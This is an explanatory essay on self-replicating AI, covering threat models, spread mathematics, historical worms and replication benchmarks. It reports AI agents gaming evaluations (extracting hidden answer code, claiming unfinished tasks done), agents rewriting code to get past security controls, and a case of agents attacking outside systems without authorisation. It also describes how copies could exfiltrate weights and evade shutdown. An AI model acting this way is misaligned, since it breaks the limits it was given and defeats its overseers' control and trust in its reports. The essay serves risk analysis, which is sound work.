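# Self-replicating AI and the case for managing the risk before it arrives

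## What AI self-replication is and how the argument runs

AI self-replication means an AI system copying itself to another machine, where the copy can run without the original. Researchers worried about this ability well before any system had it. People can usually stop a misbehaving program by switching off the computer it runs on, but this fails once the program is also running on other computers that nobody has listed. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from spreading this way across smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Both work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

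Many people conclude from warnings like this one that safeguards have to be ready before the first system that can spread exists. That may well be right, but it rests on several separate claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### What a replica is made of

The models discussed here are large mathematical functions that take in text and produce text. Training is the long computation that fits such a function to data, and it produces a file of learned numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running it to get output is called inference, which needs its own software and, for most sizeable models, specialised chips (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the weights.

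A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to an agent harness, software that gives the model a goal, picks out the commands in its output, runs them on a computer and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. An agent that copies itself has to move at least the weights and the harness, then get inference working on the new computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) adds the prompt, the written instructions that set the agent's goal, since a copy without instructions would do nothing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists much the same components in different words, naming weights, application code and "runtime environment", meaning the supporting software that a program needs.

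A model's weights are the largest part of what it must copy. One model that Air and colleagues used has 122 billion learned numbers, or parameters, and takes up about 119 gigabytes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the largest commercial models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At the same storage per parameter, 5 trillion would take up roughly five terabytes.

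What a test result means depends heavily on how strictly "working" is defined. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a demanding definition. The replica must be running and able to take requests, so a file sitting on a new disk does not count. It must also have the same functionality as the original, because only a true copy inherits the ability to copy itself again. This excludes an agent that installs a different, weaker model, which is what several earlier company tests had asked for. Finally, the replica must be separate enough to survive when someone shuts the original down. Separateness ranges from a second process on the same computer to different hardware, but only different hardware counts for much in an argument about off switches.

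Separateness also currently rules out most of the best-known models. Customers of Claude or GPT never hold the weights; they send requests to the company's servers. An agent running on one of these models could copy its harness onto a thousand machines, but every copy would stop working when the company cut the connection. To replicate in the full sense, the agent would first have to get its own weights out of the company, which the literature calls exfiltration. Open-weight models don't depend on a company's servers in this way, because anyone can download their weights.

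### The stages of replication

Replication generally has four stages. The agent first needs computing power on another machine, which it might rent, receive from a user or steal. It then needs to get the weights there, either from the machine it already runs on or, for an open-weight model, from a public download site. Next it has to start the copy by installing the supporting software, loading the weights, launching the harness and checking that the copy responds. Finally, the copy has to keep running, which means surviving restarts, paying any bills and avoiding notice by anyone who would remove it.

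An agent that is decent at each stage can still be poor at completing all of them. If it succeeds at each of four stages 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). An end-to-end test, in which the model must complete every step in one run, is therefore more informative than good scores on separate skills. Even end-to-end tests tend to leave the last stage mostly untested, though. Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues both count a replication as successful once the copy responds to requests. Surviving for weeks while people try to remove the copy is a different and probably harder task.

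### From von Neumann to METR

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself, and how complex a machine must be before its descendants can become more complex still. He answered with a paper design for a machine in an imaginary grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states. The design has a description of the machine, a constructor that can build whatever a description specifies, and a copier that duplicates descriptions. The machine uses its description twice. The constructor reads it as instructions, and then the copier duplicates it as data and puts the duplicate in the offspring. Without the second use, the description would have to contain a full description of itself as well as of the rest of the machine, which is impossible because it would have to be longer than itself.

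Like the description inside von Neumann's self-replicating machine, a weights file is both copied and read. An agent copies it as inert data, and an inference program on the new machine then reads it to run the model. Von Neumann's machine had to build its own body, while an AI agent can use other people's computers. His design was a demonstration in logic, and nobody considered it a hazard. The first full implementation appeared only in 1995, and its developers had not seen it finish a copy because that took 63 billion steps.

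The modern safety concept comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". In their definition a system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
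- turn that income, or anything else it has to trade, into extra computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list. They wanted a measure that would still bound the risk if somebody had leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the system would not need to escape. Their deeper reason for caring about replication was that it makes what AI can do harder to bound. Estimating what one agent can do in an afternoon is already hard. Once large numbers of copies run outside human control, an estimate has to cover years of running time and perhaps millions of copies, which could pool money, refine their own harness or train a successor.

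In November 2024 METR followed this with a "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct danger. Pan and colleagues quote its central claim, that autonomous replication is "a likely precursor to significant misalignment risk", where misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The damage a misaligned agent can do is limited as long as people can catch it and shut it down, and replication raises that limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses "rogue replication", for a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives the task it was deployed for and keeps running without authorisation.

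Together, METR's two accounts describe what a rogue population would need: income, computing power bought with that income, the skill to set up new copies, enough flexibility to survive setbacks, and a way to stay out of reach. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware for their 122-billion-parameter model rents for $5 to $8 an hour, so each copy on rented machines would have to earn about $44,000 to $70,000 a year to cover its rent. The smaller models they tested need hardware that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Copies on stolen machines would avoid rent, but the machines' owners might notice them.

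METR's list includes self-improvement, which people often mention alongside replication, but the two are different. Replication produces more systems of the same ability, while self-improvement produces a more able system. A worm with fixed weights could spread to a million computers without becoming more capable, and a model could help its developers train a better successor in the company's own data centre without replicating. Replication can aid self-improvement, since more copies mean more computing power for training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also raises an evolutionary route, in which copies that hide better or earn more crowd out the rest. That route needs variation, which further training or altered instructions would have to supply, because exact copies of a weights file do not vary.

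### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a system can replicate if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries without being told to. Most experiments measure capability by telling the model to replicate. When a model refused a task in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the human overseer even rewrote the refusal as a statement of willingness and let the model continue. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but a success in such a test is no evidence about what the model would do unprompted.

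Nor does a model need any propensity to be dangerous. As Pan and colleagues note, a malicious person can simply tell it to replicate.

### Three different threats

People discuss at least three dangers under the name of self-replicating AI, and they call for different evidence.

One scenario is a worm that a person launches. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Conventional worms such as WannaCry depend on flaws that their creators chose in advance, so fixing those flaws stops the spread. An AI worm would carry or download a model and use it to work out how to break into each new machine. Because a person supplies the motive, the model needs only the capability. Air and colleagues argue that state-backed groups and criminals both have reasons to want such a worm. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no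 longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also considered human attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems moving across the internet on their own.

A rogue model is one that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organisation. Unlike a worm that someone launches, a rogue model that spreads on its own initiative needs the propensity to replicate as well as the capability. Air and colleagues think that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. They also point to practical barriers. A closed model would have to exfiltrate or recreate its weights and then find hardware big enough to run them. Rogue models and launched worms differ in how the spreading starts, but the difference can blur later, because a worm that its author can no longer recall poses much the same problem for everyone else.

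A self-replicating superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a sufficiently advanced system that places copies of itself in scattered data centres, diverts money to larger projects and blackmails its opponents. Replication is only one of its tools, and most of the danger comes from its intelligence. Nobody can run an experiment on such a system today, so the case rests on reasoning about what it could do. Results from small models on TV boxes provide very little evidence for or against that case.

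The reaction to Anthropic's warning shows how easily people confuse a rogue model with a worm that someone launches. Nolan's article uses the term "rogue AI", though the researchers had told their test program to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the programs spread because someone had told them to. This is a strong reply to fears of a rogue model, but it has almost no force against fears of a launched worm, since an attacker would give the same instruction.

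### The argument in steps

The case for acting early has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI system able to replicate could run where nobody can switch it off.
2. Removing copies once they have spread is much harder than preventing them.
3. The capability may arrive soon, or without clear warning.
4. Safeguards take time to build.
5. Therefore people must build the safeguards first.

The claim that self-replicating AI could not be switched off means that no one would both know where all the copies are and have authority over all the machines. It is not literally true, since every computer has an owner and a power supply. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes loss of control in similar terms, as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. Laboratory tests of capability are evidence for or against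 this premise, and for the rogue model, so are tests and incidents that reveal motive. The best objection is that large models are hard to copy unnoticed. One of the experts in Live Science's article remarked that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network", because hundreds of gigabytes moving through a monitored network would attract attention. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable, so the strength of this objection depends heavily on how quickly that trade-off eases.

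Whether removal is harder than prevention depends mostly on how fast copies multiply compared with how fast defenders find and delete them. The theory of how infections spread and the long record of ordinary computer worms help answer this, though an AI worm might change its methods when defenders close a gap.

The timing premise is that self-replicating AI could arrive soon or without clear warning, and either is enough for the argument. Forecasts are relevant to the first claim, and how well past tests predicted later models is relevant to the second. In the 2023 METR study, four agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from capable of autonomous replication. But they declined to rule it out for a next generation trained with about 100 times the effective computing power, and they expected that further training of the existing models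 could produce much more competent agents. If so, a low score is weak reassurance, though steadily rising scores do give some warning if people act on them.

Few people would dispute that safeguards take time. The evidence comes from other technologies and from how long companies and governments have taken to write rules for this one. But the premise matters only relative to when the capability will arrive. Five years of preparation is too slow if the capability is one year away, but comfortable if it is twenty years away.

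Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion also requires that the harm be large enough to justify preparing for it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues supply this step by holding that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. This judgement about stakes fits the superintelligence far better than the worm. Someone who expects replicating AI to be a nuisance on the scale of past worms could accept every premise and still see no emergency. The conclusion also depends on a less explicit assumption that safeguards designed before anyone has seen the system in action will be the right ones.

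## How fast copies could spread and how hard they are to remove

The race between copying and deleting follows the same simple mathematics that biologists worked out long ago for epidemics and animal populations. There is also a long record of attempts to clear computer worms off the internet.

### A model of growth

Suppose each copy makes b new working copies a day on average. Suppose also that copies disappear at a rate of c per copy per day, because defenders delete them, hardware fails or bills go unpaid. The number of copies then changes by (b − c)N a day, and a population that starts at N(0) reaches, after t days,

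N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − c)t)

If b is larger than c, the population doubles every 0.69/(b − c) days, regardless of its size. If c is larger, the population shrinks by a constant percentage each day.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses the same equation for populations of AI agents, with b as the chance that an attempt to set up new agents succeeds multiplied by the number of agents each success adds. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts, but sets up three more agents when it does, adds an average of 0.3 agents per attempt. The population grows if fewer than 30% of agents disappear in the time an attempt takes. So a low success rate in a test is not evidence that a population would die out, unless failed attempts are also slow or likely to get the agent caught.

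If the number of copies doubled every 3 days when nobody removed any (an illustrative figure), one copy would become about 1,000 in 30 days (ten doublings) and about a million in 60. The population would grow by 26% a day, so defenders would have to find and remove about 21% of all copies every day to hold the number level (1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 0.21). That is more than 200 copies on day 30, which a few competent teams might manage, and more than 200,000 on day 60.

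Even if defenders remove more than 21% of copies a day, eliminating them all can be slow. At 30% a day, the population shrinks by about 12% a day, so going from a million copies to one takes about 110 days. Starting from 1,000 copies, it takes about 55 days.

Delay therefore gives the copies time to multiply. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and in 10 days the illustrative population grows tenfold. In their laboratory tests, a single replication took under an hour, but a real doubling time would also include the time needed to find suitable machines, which nobody has measured on the open internet.

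Defenders may also remove no copies at first. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) sets the removal rate for that incident at zero, because there is no record of anyone removing an attacking agent and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July. The agents were not a self-replicating population, but the incident is a reason not to assume that removal starts immediately.

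### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists often compare spread with removal using the reproduction number, R. Here, R is the average number of successful new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. A copy lasts 1/c days on average and makes b successful copies a day, so R = b/c. The population grows only if R is above 1.

In the illustrative example, b is about 0.23 a day. If defenders find half of all copies within 10 days, and are equally likely to find a copy on any day, the average copy lasts about 14 days and R is about 3.3. The population still doubles every 4.3 days, instead of every 3. To bring R below 1, defenders would have to cut the average copy's life to less than 4.3 days.

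When R is below 1, an outbreak ends without extraordinary effort. A single escaped copy leads to an average of two copies in total, counting itself, if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, adds that copies with an R below 1 can still accumulate if a growing source, such as a company's own fleet of agents, keeps producing them.

When R is above 1, luck matters a lot at the start. In this model, the descendants of a single copy die out by chance with probability 1/R, so with an R of 2, half of all single escapes die out. If ten copies escape at the same R, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. This is a good theoretical reason to think that prevention is easier than removal, because a modest effort at the beginning can end the outbreak, while the same effort later barely changes the growth rate.

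Crawley and Tanaka argue that agents could make the start even more important by working together. In their model, an attempt is more likely to succeed when more agents share the work, so a population grows only if it is above a critical size, and shrinks if it is below it, even though the individual agents are equally capable. In one example, attempts by 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. Under the assumed benefit from teamwork, growth begins at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that the AI model was safe at any scale.

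The figure of 463 comes from assumed values, and Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory. The theory also leaves out a probable disadvantage of size, since a larger population may be easier to detect. If a threshold exists, it would help defenders too. They would only have to push the population below it, and the remaining copies would decline without further action.

### What could keep R below 1

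The number of copies can't grow exponentially forever, because they run out of machines. If K machines are suitable and copies search among them at random, each copy's replication rate falls from b to b(1 − N/K) as the number of copies, N, grows. The population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at K(1 − 1/R), where new copies only replace the ones that disappear. With an R of 3.3, this is about 70% of all suitable machines.

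For AI, K is hard to estimate. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI-driven worm in an isolated test network. Using sales figures, they estimated that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs were shipped over four years, most with enough memory to run the worm's model on a single chip. But a copy also has to be able to reach a machine and break into it. Air and colleagues think that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. If copies could take over one in a thousand of the GPUs shipped (another invented number), there would be room for 15,000 to 20,000 single-GPU copies, and the illustrative population would reach that limit after about six weeks.

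The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly gets around this limit. On a machine without a GPU, it installs only the harness, which sends its requests to a model running on another infected machine. These copies are not full replicas, but they give the worm more machines to attack from.

Running costs affect c. If copies cannot pay for the hardware they rent, their population shrinks even if no one tries to remove them. Theft removes this limit because, as Guan and colleagues point out, each new infection on stolen hardware costs the attacker nothing.

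Patching lowers b because each protected machine is one fewer target. As with vaccination, partial coverage can be enough. Under random search, R falls below 1 once patches protect more than a share 1 − 1/R of the suitable machines, which is half of them if R is 2 and 70% if R is 3.3. But a patch closes only one way in, and the machine is vulnerable again if the attacker can invent another.

Guan and colleagues note that surviving copies can also retake machines that defenders have cleaned. The infection can then persist at a steady level indefinitely, like an illness that people can catch repeatedly. If every cleaned machine is also patched against reinfection, a worm eventually runs out of machines to infect.

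Some evidence suggests that exponential growth is too pessimistic an assumption. In the test network of 33 machines, infections grew roughly linearly and then slowed, taking about five days to reach half the machines. Growth is exponential only if each new copy replicates about as fast as the earlier ones, and copies that compete for the same few targets or wait for the same GPUs will replicate more slowly. A network this small can't establish how a large outbreak would behave, but the formula is probably best treated as an upper limit on growth for a given b and c, at least when agents don't gain from working together.

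### When copying leads to evolution

So far, every copy in the model has been identical. Evolution requires that copies differ, that descendants inherit the differences, and that some differences lead to more descendants. Exact copies of a weights file meet none of these conditions, so the AI gets no better at hiding, however large its population becomes.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) tested several ways a language model might produce altered copies of itself. Most of the experiments used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Even the largest of these is about 100,000 times smaller than the 122-billion-parameter model Air and colleagues used. The small models could do little besides reproduce themselves and, in some runs, play a simple game.

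In the basic version, a model outputs a program of 1,791 bytes, and running the program trains a new model to output the same program. Errors in the output act as mutations. At first every mutation was fatal, because almost any random change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then designed a deliberately poor copier with about 27,000 parameters, including settings that a mutation could change slightly without breaking the program. A hundred of these competed for a fixed amount of computing power. Within 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%, and two mutations accounted for the change. This is evolution by natural selection, although the trait that improved was the accuracy of copying.

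A model that copies its weights and mutates them directly would be more worrying, because it avoids retraining. Hintze tried this with a model of 10,761 weights, whose survival depended partly on its score in a game of catching falling blocks. The experiment ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations instead acquired a mutation that disabled the mutating step, after which they made perfect copies and stopped evolving.

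Hintze's one test on a real language model used Qwen3-0.6B, which is among the smallest available at 0.6 billion parameters. This parent model generated text, and a child model was trained on it. After two billion tokens (word fragments) and about two days on a high-end GPU, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. Producing a hundred better children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that large models are not on course to replicate this way for now.

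That conclusion is convincing for blind mutation, but there are easier sources of variation. Hintze discusses, but does not test, a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy a little further on data that it also passes on. The harness can also change without any training. Guan and colleagues saw their agent occasionally rewrite its own code to get past local security controls, and a descendant could inherit such a change. Such changes come from a system working to solve a problem, so they may be useful much more often than random errors.

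If inherited differences do arise, removal becomes harder, because defenders catch the copies that are easiest to detect and the ones they miss go on to reproduce. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels compare this to incomplete antibiotic treatment, which promotes resistant bacteria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the point and agrees that self-reproducing AI in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out. But he doubts that such AI is close, because people still choose which AI systems survive, much as breeders choose among dogs. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry concede that the self-copying seen so far is not a product of evolution, but they argue that it opens a route to evolution outside human control.

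### Five computer worms

Ordinary computer worms provide the only large-scale evidence of how removal works in practice. The five below span almost thirty years and infected very different kinds of machines.

| Worm | Speed | Machines infected | What stopped the spread | How long it lingered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Across the United States within hours | About 6,000, a rough guess | Disconnection, then fixes from university programmers | Days |
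| Slammer (2003) | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000 | Saturated networks, then filtering and patches | Traces for more than a decade |
| Conficker (2008) | Millions of machines within about two months | Estimates from about 5 to 15 million | Patches, and a coalition that blocked its control channel | Nearly a million machines after six years |
| Mirai (2016) | Doubled every 75 minutes at first | About 600,000 at its peak | No single measure; numbers fell over months | Variants still circulate |
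| WannaCry (2017) | Hundreds of thousands of machines within days | More than 200,000 | A built-in kill switch, then patches | Altered versions for years |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on 2 November 1988, when the internet had perhaps 60,000 computers. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. The copies piled up and slowed machines so much that the worm was impossible to miss. Programmers at a few universities analyzed it and circulated fixes within about a day. The internet was small and its administrators largely knew each other, and no later worm on the list disappeared so completely.

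Slammer is the clearest case of a worm spreading faster than people could respond. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The team's announcement to network operators, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), reports at least 75,000 victims and adds that the true number was probably considerably higher. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues) calls the human response ineffective because the worm spread so quickly.

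Slammer's growth also matched the standard model of random search for roughly the first 40 seconds, before crowded networks slowed it down, according to the team's slides, also titled *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. The slides also explain how one engineering detail made Slammer spread much faster than Code Red, a 2001 worm that searched at random too. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, so it managed about six attempts a second and doubled about every 40 minutes. Slammer sent copies without waiting, up to 28,000 a second on a fast connection.

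In principle, prevention was easy, because Microsoft had released a patch about six months before Slammer, about a month before Conficker and about two months before WannaCry. But millions of owners had not installed the patches. This complicates the claim that prevention is easier than removal. Prevention took far less work per machine, but it depended on the same scattered and inattentive people who later failed to clean up.

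The best evidence on clean-up comes from the Conficker worm. Infected machines contacted a changing list of internet addresses for instructions, and a coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses first. The worm's creators could no longer command the machines, but the worm remained on them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned them. National clean-up programmes had no visible effect, and infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

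Mirai infected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) traced its growth to about 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak in November 2016. Restarting a device erased the worm from its memory, but the password stayed the same, so another infected device could reinfect it within minutes. This is a real example of the repeat infections in the theory above. Mirai's creators published the code, so arresting them did not end the outbreak.

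WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, was stopped by luck. Before running, it tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got a response, so the address worked as a kill switch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address within hours of the outbreak on 12 May 2017, without at first knowing what this would do. In 2019 the security company Sophos reported that thousands of altered versions were still circulating. The versions behind nearly all its detections could bypass the kill switch, and most of those could no longer encrypt files. This could have happened without anyone planning it, because versions that the switch could shut down stopped spreading, leaving only those that could bypass it. Müller and colleagues expect this result from incomplete control.

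### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

The worms are evidence that nobody can simply switch off a program once it has spread. The owners of the infected machines had to clean them up, and many didn't know their machines were infected or didn't care. Air and colleagues expect that self-replicating agents would also have "no single off switch" once they leave the infrastructure they started on.

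Self-replicating AI could be harder to stop than earlier worms. Defenders stopped Conficker and WannaCry from doing what they were built to do without removing every copy, by exploiting Conficker's control channel and WannaCry's kill switch. An AI agent that runs its own weights and decides its own next step needs neither, so defenders would have to find the copies themselves. The Conficker record suggests that finding the last million copies is very slow.

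Model size is the best reason to expect slower spread. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, and the 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues used is about 300 million times larger. Sending one copy of that model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than two and a half hours, enough time for Slammer to send more than 250 million copies. Breaking in is slow too. The worm built by Guan and colleagues needed hundreds of model calls for each target, which they say leaves defenders more time than a conventional worm would. Even if the spread took a week rather than ten minutes, a committee would have little time to respond.

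Most devices also cannot run a capable model. The cameras and routers that Mirai infected could not, nor could most of the neglected office computers on which Conficker survived. Machines that can run one tend to be expensive, and someone usually monitors their use. If a million data-centre GPUs ran an unauthorised program for six years, somebody would very likely notice the cost. Detection is less certain over days or weeks because, as Air and colleagues note, large model transfers and busy GPUs are routine in AI work.

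Malware writers and defenders have fought for decades without a catastrophe, and Boudry expects the same back-and-forth with AI. This is a fair argument about past malware, but part of that good record reflects what attackers chose to do. Slammer disrupted networks without a destructive payload, which its designers could easily have included. The argument also assumes that defenders will keep learning faster than the worm. That was a safe assumption when worms could not learn, but an AI worm might.

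On balance, the record supports the premise that removal is harder if the goal is to eliminate every copy. Keeping the number of copies tolerably small is much easier, and looks achievable while capable models need scarce hardware. But they may not need it for long. The two smaller models that succeeded in the tests by Air and colleagues already fall within the size range that the research group Epoch AI considers suitable for a top consumer graphics card. As models of this size improve, more and more home computers will become suitable hosts, and their owners are the least likely to notice or remove an infection.

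## Tests of the separate skills and of copying onto open machines

Calculations of how a model could spread only matter if it can make a working copy of itself. From 2023 to 2025, researchers mostly tested this in two simplified ways. Some tested the skills needed for replication one task at a time. Others asked the model to make a complete copy of itself, but on a machine it could already access.

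### The first tests

In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on twelve tasks, giving each agent one attempt per task. Three used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the fourth used an early Claude model. The easiest tasks included finding a password on a computer, and harder ones included installing an open-source language model on a rented server. The team thought the two hardest tasks were nearly as difficult as real replication. One was to carry out an email scam against a student who had agreed to take part, and the other was to retrain a model to handle longer texts.

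The agents often wrote sensible plans and got many individual steps right, then failed when something went wrong. In the scam task, one agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name as the target and personalised the email to that person.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were easier than replication, so an agent that could replicate should have passed most or all of them. Failing them is therefore good evidence that an agent can't replicate, but passing them would have proved little, especially because the testers supplied account logins for most tasks. The failures are evidence only about these four agents, because a better harness can improve the same model's performance.

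### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues. They adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a breakdown to the smaller failures that would have to occur first. Here the breakdown is an AI system replicating in the wild, and the smaller events are the things the system would have to succeed at first. The analysis produced four domains.

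| Domain | What the model has to do | Example task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power for new copies | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good at renting machines and moving cryptocurrency, but no success at identity checks |
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move weights to another server past security of varying strength | Success against simple security, difficulty with realistic defences |
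| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Copy a model and harness across a network so that the copy can do the same | Weak |
| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Weak |

The benchmark has 20 families of related tasks and, according to the paper's abstract, 86 individual tasks, which the team ran on five models. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement lists 65 tasks in the text but 86 under a diagram, and seven models, of which it charts the best five. The abstract probably counts only those five. In both places, the main result is that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions.

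Those percentages sound more impressive than they are, because the measure is pass@10, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model can score 50% in a family while failing about 14 tries out of 15, since a p of 6.7% is enough (0.933^10 is about 0.5).

Whether pass@10 is too generous depends on what happens after a failed try. An agent that must get through four stages, with a 6.7% chance of success per try, completes all four about one time in 16 if it gets ten tries at each stage, but only about one time in 50,000 if it gets one. An agent that fails to open a cloud account can usually try again a few minutes later, so pass@10 seems a reasonable measure for that task. An agent that fails while trying to move its weights out of a company may alert the security team, so the success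 rate on the first try is much more relevant there.

The scores could also be too low, because a model that can do a task but avoids it gets the same mark as one that can't. Some models reported finishing a task on which they had taken no action. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue, or skipped the parts that seemed ethically dubious.

Every model failed the identity check, which required producing a selfie and a matching fake ID good enough to pass a simple version of the "know your customer" checks that banks and exchanges use. AISI inferred that models would have serious trouble using the ordinary financial system without a human helper. It also expected scores to rise substantially with newer image generators, some of which appeared soon after the tests.

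Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks. Here too, AISI reasons that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can might still fail to combine them. Companies can use a model's failure on these tasks in an inability argument, which defends releasing a model on the grounds that it can't cause the harm in question.

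However, the argument only works for routes to replication that need every branch of the tree. A worm that a person launches with an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, and if it runs on hacked machines, it doesn't need a bank account. Two of the four domains are therefore largely irrelevant to such a worm, and a model's failure to pass an identity check is no reassurance. Human help removes obstacles in the same way, and Black and colleagues name it as one way the capability could soon emerge. RepliBench is better evidence about a rogue model that starts inside a company and has to cover its own costs.

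### The trend since 2023

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages of replication, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate.

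This is fast progress, but the 60% score is an average, which hides the weakest stage. It doesn't mean that models have a 60% chance of replicating, or even that they are 60% of the way there. Suppose a model succeeds 95%, 95%, 40% and 10% of the time at four stages (invented figures). Its average is 60%, but it completes all four only 3.6% of the time. If the last stage then improves from 10% to 80%, the average rises to about 78%, while the chance of completing all four rises eightfold, to 29%. So the average could rise steadily while the ability people are worried about jumps suddenly. Scores for each stage, especially persistence, would give better warning.

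Evidence from 2026 is less direct. By May 2026, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. In one such simulation in the 2025 report, success rates were low on the second and third of nine stages. The results suggest that models have become much better at completing long chains of steps, which earlier agents did badly, though the simulations may differ in difficulty and don't test replication.

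METR has judged the risk of rogue replication from a general measure of ability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even under an aggressive extrapolation, it expected OpenAI's horizons to stay below 20 hours for the next six months, barring a break in the trend. It considered this too short for rogue replication, which it called very unlikely in that period. A rogue agent would have to run complicated operations reliably while police and fraud teams tried to stop it, and METR had found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

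That argument became harder to apply in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

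METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Two of the three are above 20 hours, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol can replicate, because METR had said only that horizons below 20 hours were too short for the danger, not how long would be enough. But anyone reusing the November reasoning for this model must first decide how to treat the cheating.

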